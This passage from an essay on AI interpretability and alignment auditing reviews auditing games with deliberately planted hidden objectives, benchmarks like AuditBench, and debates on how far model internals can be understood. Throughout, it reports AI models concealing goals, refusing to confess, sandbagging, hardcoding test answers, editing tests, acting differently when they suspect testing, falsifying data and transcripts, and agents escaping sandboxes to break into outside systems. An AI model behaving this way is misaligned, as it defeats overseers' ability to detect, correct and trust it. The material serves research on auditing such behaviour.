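Anthropic's 2025 game used the model described earlier, which recommends chocolate to please graders. The documents that planted its goal described a made-up Oxford study of 52 preferences that graders supposedly share. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the hidden objective.

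People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the same game to develop them.

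Finding the training data was a large part of winning. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped only when their training data included the planted documents, so they may have worked mainly as a way to search for those documents. A company looking for an unknown flaw might have no such documents to find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the investigator had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited graders' errors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, investigators with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even if they had other interpretability tools.

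Reading activations helped, although most investigations still failed. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of graders. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits found, but they helped the investigator connect a habit to its cause. They didn't help when the investigator could limit the search to the part of the training data that held the planted documents.

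The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it may have drawn on information it already contained about the invented study. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence that the NLA read the idea from a particular activation.

### Fifty-six flawed models

A single game can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in using either documents about it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

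The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, studied a flawed model and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. This rule is generous, because somebody with ten explanations of a test edit would still have to choose one. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, also a black-box method, raised the rate to 58.0%. A second model wrote many varied openings, the flawed model continued them as plain text outside the chat format, and the investigator read the results.

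White-box tools, including SAEs, activation oracles and steering vectors, did worse than the best black-box tools. Whether they improved on ordinary chat depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training not to confess | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
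| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each comparison is based on 224 runs with ordinary chat, so the standard error is about 3 points and the two losses could be due to chance. The gain may be slightly inflated because the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the models with the weaker training.

White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. However, it also noticed this in 15 runs with a black-box tool. In another case, which resembles the test edit, a model wrote the expected test answers straight into its code. The SAE produced a relevant feature, about the format of programming problems, but the investigator followed it up with general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

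Black-box methods don't always work best. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a different game in which investigators with only black-box access couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, and only seven passed. The standard, set in advance, required a model to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Because the ordinary model was Qwen3-14B, the screening apparently concerned the smaller versions that Sheshadri and colleagues also released, not the Llama models behind the results above. Even so, it would be unfair to fault an investigator for missing a behaviour that a model rarely shows.

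An auditing game also needs innocent models, or an investigator could do well by always reporting a problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither innocent one. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. Also, with only two innocent models, an auditor who wrongly flags half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

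### Convincing results from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the software had made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one, researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random parameters, and a probe could predict whether a review was positive better than chance. A random network scrambles its input but preserves information about the words, so a probe can learn which patterns go with praise.

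SAEs have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from random networks often scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On activations from real models, SAEs with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

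The remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and count only how much better it does on the real one. The developer could feed the recorded runs through a copy of the agent's model with random parameters and train the same probe on its activations. If the probe predicts test edits with 80% accuracy on the real model and 75% on the random copy, most of its success comes from the words in the transcript. Milder controls, such as randomising only a few layers or using a half-trained copy, can show which part of the model matters.

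### Several explanations that all fit

A real mechanism can also have more than one convincing explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are different ways to compute it:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Different algorithms can always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. One study tested networks small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute the output. Many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The study also swapped intermediate values and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used a given algorithm. Two incompatible algorithms passed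 this test perfectly in the same network.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to catch a wrong explanation. An agent has far more possible inputs, but also far more possible explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why it can be hard to tell which explanation is right. Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, and it helps to allow only simple ones. At other times, several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour alone, and only more targeted interventions can reveal them. For example, the agent at step 41 might have both a belief that the test is wrong and a tendency to get tests passing, either of which would lead to the edit. If the developer removed one at a time, the agent would still make the edit, and the developer might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would show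 that they did.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether people need a unique explanation, since one that lets them predict and control the behaviour may be enough. Whether the developer needs one depends on the remedy. If two explanations both call for a clearer specification, the developer doesn't have to choose between them, but the choice matters if one of them calls for retraining the agent.

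### Stopping at the first good story

Anthropic's auditing agents often became fixated on an early hypothesis, as did investigators in the game with NLAs. Those who could search all the training data did worse than those limited to the part with the planted documents, because they assumed the flaw came from later training and mostly searched there. In AuditBench, one model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

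Investigators who start separately are less likely to share the same early mistake, so pooling their work is a good remedy, but only if somebody then compares their findings. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but only one of the ten answers might be correct. An investigator working alone can list the rival explanations at the start and look for a result that would rule out the favourite.

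### Graders that share the bias

Language models grade most of these experiments, and they can make the same mistakes as the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. If a grader, like the agent, gave Monday as the correct arrival date for a Friday order, it might readily accept the explanation that the agent edited the test because the test was wrong.

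Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how language models and people rated the same samples of a model's behaviour. The language models' ratings tended to match what the model reported about itself, but the people's ratings did not. A researcher who used only model judges might conclude that self-reports are accurate.

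*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that model judges favour answers they take to be their own, and recommends never using the evaluated model as a judge. The broader remedy is to check each grader against cases with known answers, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in part. Two of them graded 186 NLA descriptions by hand for signs that the model suspected a test, and agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time. For the auditing game, the team adjusted the grader until it matched their own verdicts on 22 reports. They didn't report a check on fresh reports, and one change gave more credit for evidence from inside the model, the kind that NLAs supply. That change may well be fair, but testing the grader on a second set of hand-graded reports would make the result more convincing.

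### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The main argument for model organisms is that researchers already know the right answer. If a tool can't find a flaw that they planted, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones, since the researchers trained the models to hide them.

Tools from these games have also helped with flaws that arose naturally. Anthropic used NLAs to find the faulty training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 reply in Russian. The model also kept answering 48 to a maths problem although its own calculations gave 24, and NLAs helped trace this to its training data too.

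On the other hand, researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model's activations, while a flaw that develops over months of varied training may be spread more widely. Planted flaws are also simple enough to describe in a sentence. By contrast, Anthropic searched for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, and there may not be one.

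Auditors' success in a game can also depend on something other than the quality of their explanations. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors who used only black-box methods did much better on models that readily put their planted bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). A benchmark full of such models would partly measure how readily they state their biases.

The success rates for planted flaws probably don't carry over to natural ones. In AuditBench, the average rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours and the same tools. If the method of planting makes that much difference, nobody knows what the rate would be for a natural flaw. The games are better for comparing tools, but only if a tool does well across several kinds of training. Natural flaws that researchers later trace to a confirmed cause, like the Russian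 replies, would be a better test, but there are few of them so far.

### A benchmark for long runs

A benchmark for explaining runs has to test whether a method can identify why an agent took a particular action, whereas auditing games test whether what is wrong with a model can be found. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a benchmark needs a common format for logs from different agents, causes that lie far back in the run, and labels for both single causes and chains of causes, and that it should be easy to extend to new agents.

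Their own benchmark has 1,351 runs and covers ordinary actions and refusals as well as harmful actions, so it could include a case like the test edit, where nothing visibly failed. But the longest run has only 97 components (each a message or a tool call with its result), and most are much shorter. Language models labelled the causes, with some human review, and nobody re-ran the agents to confirm those causes.

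The baseline scores show that such a benchmark is hard to interpret. One method, which follows Qian and colleagues, measures how much each new component raises the probability of the action. It picked the labelled cause 62% of the time for ordinary actions and 34% for harmful ones. Removing one component at a time did much better on harmful actions in the two largest groups of runs, at about 60%, but reached only 37% on ordinary ones. In one of those groups, the labelled cause came immediately before the harmful action in at least half of the runs, so always blaming the previous component would have beaten the method based on rising probability, which was right 31% of the time.

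*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) adds that an action may have several correct explanations, depending on the question. If an agent issues a refund, an investigator might want to know which policy permitted it or where the agent got the amount. The paper's benchmark, A³Bench, therefore pairs each action with a specific question.

No current benchmark properly tests explanations of long runs. A benchmark that did would need runs of hundreds of steps, including some where the harness compacts the context, and saved environments so that researchers could confirm each cause by re-running the agent. It would include both natural and planted mistakes. It would also need simple rules as baselines, since a classifier that only counted words did so well on *Who&When Pro*. To test explanations of motives, researchers could train several agents to take the same action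 for different reasons and give them the same tasks. An investigator would then see the same edit from Tuesday to Monday in several logs and have to work out which agent believed the test was wrong.

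## Is partial understanding enough?

The developer in the delivery-date example could compare the test files before and after every run and undo any edits without learning why the agent made them. That is probably enough for a delivery function, but it may not be for agents that can break into companies or do research unsupervised. Researchers disagree about how much more they need to understand.

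### Reverse-engineering the whole model

Some researchers want to explain as much of a model as they can, because a partial explanation may leave out what matters most. If an agent's plan to deceive its users took up 0.1% of its computation, an explanation of the other 99.9% could look excellent and still omit the plan.

One obstacle has been that many neurons, the individual units in a model's MLPs, seemed to have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the concepts, but they then study an imperfect copy of the network.

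Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped find. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network, InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. He blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on its architecture. With later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

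He makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each side, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied, even by its most generous measure. He argues that many apparent mixtures of functions come from a neuron's original function broadening during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

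Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Others are less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both views appear in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

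Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining what it contributes to a decision. Even the unlabelled remainder is large. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, 2% of the poles would be 40,000, and some of those could be important.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) answer part of Potts's complaint. They report that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. They tested descriptions partly by using them to predict when neurons would fire, and they compared neurons with random directions, a kind of control that many earlier studies lacked. But they also describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "tornado" mode, which an investigator would miss if they labelled the neuron from its usual activity.

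Other researchers can now check such labels. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026), the site made 8.6 million neurons from nine models available to browse in November, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

### Working on the problem at hand

Nanda once hoped for full understanding himself, but he told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of this hope is probably dead. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind explained what it was doing instead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

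The team's work on SAEs had persuaded them to change course. They spent much of 2024 on it and measured progress largely by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with few features. That score improved, but they couldn't tell what the improvement was good for. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. They reduced their work on SAEs but didn't abandon it, because SAEs were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

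The shutdown experiment described earlier is their model of a good investigation, because they stopped as soon as the simplest methods had answered the question. Simple methods matter even more for agents because, according to the DeepMind team, most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those that involve agents and long chains of thought (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

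Anthropic's team had long aimed at full understanding but made a similar move over the following year, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey gives another practical reason. After the break-ins and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, the company needs to find the causes of unwanted behaviour and explain them publicly. Those investigations often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

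yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that this approach will improve measurements without producing understanding. Interpretability research has two scoreboards, one for what people learn about a model and one for whether a safety metric improves. Because the metric is easier to see, it ends up deciding which research survives. Methods that look inside a model also cost more than prompting but have to beat it on the same tasks, so research that might have paid off later gets dropped.

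yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which may describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain and can't show which part of the activation led to a sentence. Both criticisms are fair. But an NLA also led Anthropic to the mistranslated training data behind Claude's Russian replies, so a tool can help people find a true cause without explaining the mechanism in between.

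Nanda and colleagues also say that a task can test understanding directly. Investigators can try to find a model's hidden goal, or use their explanation of the model to predict what it will do. They admit that people can over-optimise any such measure. A lie detector that only recognises sentences like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss a model that lies strategically.

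In a comment on the DeepMind statement, Richard Ngo argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. He worries that a field that funds only projects with a clear route to impact within ten years may never produce a theory of intelligence. The DeepMind researchers concede that he may be right, and want some of the field to keep doing undirected research. But they think too many researchers already do it because they enjoy it, and suggest pausing after about two weeks to check whether the work is making progress. A two-week check seems sensible for choosing the next experiment, but it would be a poor way to judge Cammarata's hypothesis, which took many months of looking at neurons.

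### Relying on tests and training

One could also test what a model does without examining its internals. There is a good case for this approach, though it appears more often as an objection to interpretability than as a research programme. Models harm users through their actions, which tests measure directly. In AuditBench, the best black-box tool found more planted flaws than any tool that read activations. Training on ethical reasons also greatly reduced misconduct in Claude models, although nobody knew which internal changes were responsible.

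Rare failures are a problem for this view. Suppose an agent completes n test runs without misbehaving. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate of misbehaviour p that still fits this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that never misbehaves in 3,000 test runs could still misbehave in about one run in a thousand. If customers ran it a million times a month, that would be about 1,000 cases a month. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo Research's simulated task, so a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this behavior.

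Broad testing doesn't prevent surprises either. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, describes tests across a broad range of circumstances, but also links to an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, some of them during the company's internal use.

Still, rare failures are mainly a reason to monitor agents after release, and a monitor can do that by reading only their text and actions. A better reason to look inside models is that some behave differently when tested, and more tests won't help if the agent recognises all of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to suspect a test without writing that it did. In one set of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only when Anthropic steered it away from recognising tests.

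Nanda and colleagues describe the steering experiment as a case of interpretability researchers repairing a broken evaluation. This is a little generous, since it is unclear what else the steering changed. But the experiment did show that a score of zero was weak evidence of good behaviour, which the behavioural results alone would not have shown.

Developers can make tests more realistic, or replay recordings of real incidents, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 run. This helps, but testers still need to know whether the model believed the situation was real. If the model doesn't mention being tested, they have to look at its activations or accept the uncertainty.

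### Letting the model explain itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models actively help people understand them. A model would hold a long conversation with a person, work out what that person knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations as a good teacher would. "Agentic" here describes a model that takes the initiative in explaining, even if the model it explains is not an agent.

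This goes further than questioning an agent after a run, because the developer in the delivery-date example might never think to ask about compaction. A model that noticed its context no longer contained any rule about test files could report this without being asked and suggest a way to check.

Kim and colleagues worry mainly that people will fall behind as models learn things no human knows. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

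There is some evidence that people can learn from a network. Been Kim tested this by having chess grandmasters solve puzzles built around concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas, though it is hard to judge how fully. But they didn't converse with AlphaZero, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn from a network through conversation. A chess player can also test an idea on the board without relying on anyone's honesty, whereas the developer has no such check for an agent's account of its motives.

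The method therefore depends on a cooperative model, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They think methods that inspect a model directly are better suited to high-stakes safety work, where the model may be deceptive. But they suggest one way to use conversation there, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would change a model's activations while it explained what was happening, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes it didn't control.

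A contradiction wouldn't prove that the model was lying, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described schoolbook addition instead of the method it had used, even though it had no reason to deceive anyone. Researchers would first need to know how often an honest model contradicts itself under the same treatment.

It is also hard to measure whether such a conversation has worked. Each person's replies change what the model says next, so two users may receive different explanations and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models in place of people for some tests, and checking whether the conversations help with a practical task such as debugging. The practical test matters more, because people can come away from a fluent explanation confident but mistaken.

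### Where the disagreements are

Some of these differences are only about emphasis. Nanda helped write both the DeepMind statement and the proposal for agentic interpretability, and his team would welcome a full reverse-engineering method that was shown to work. Lindsey's team likes to explore a strange behaviour freely and use a measurable task mainly as a final check, while Nanda's team usually wants such a task much earlier.

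Researchers disagree about how long written reasoning will stay useful. Nanda told Wiblin that being able to read it is "so convenient" but "also very fragile". If it stays informative for years, developers can investigate most incidents by reading it and re-running the agent. Otherwise, they will soon need methods for reading activations over long runs.

The same incident can support either view. In July 2026, agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. On the other hand, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability,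 and that the investigators couldn't query the main model. Henry concludes that the incident doesn't show the model's internals are unreadable, because they weren't read. That is true, but nobody has shown that reading the model's activations would have revealed more than the transcripts did.

People also disagree about whether full understanding is possible in time. Nanda and colleagues base their advice partly on the view that AI able to match people at most intellectual work may arrive fairly soon. Someone who expects to have 30 years could accept all their evidence and still choose to pursue reverse-engineering. Cammarata answers that the work may be much smaller than it looked, and that AI agents can run many of the experiments. The two sides could test whether neuron-level explanations predict an agent's choices on new tasks better than a probe or a careful reading of the transcript.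 If the explanations did, the pragmatists would have a reason to use them too.

In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he doesn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want, but he thinks partial methods can still make AI considerably safer. That is a good argument for using these methods, but it doesn't settle which agents are safe to deploy with only them. A company can tolerate an agent that edits a test once in a thousand runs, because it can compare the files and undo the change. But if an agent releases a malicious package, the company can't undo the harm to strangers who have already installed it. For an agent with that kind of access, the company would need either much better evidence about the agent's motives or limits that hold whatever those motives are.
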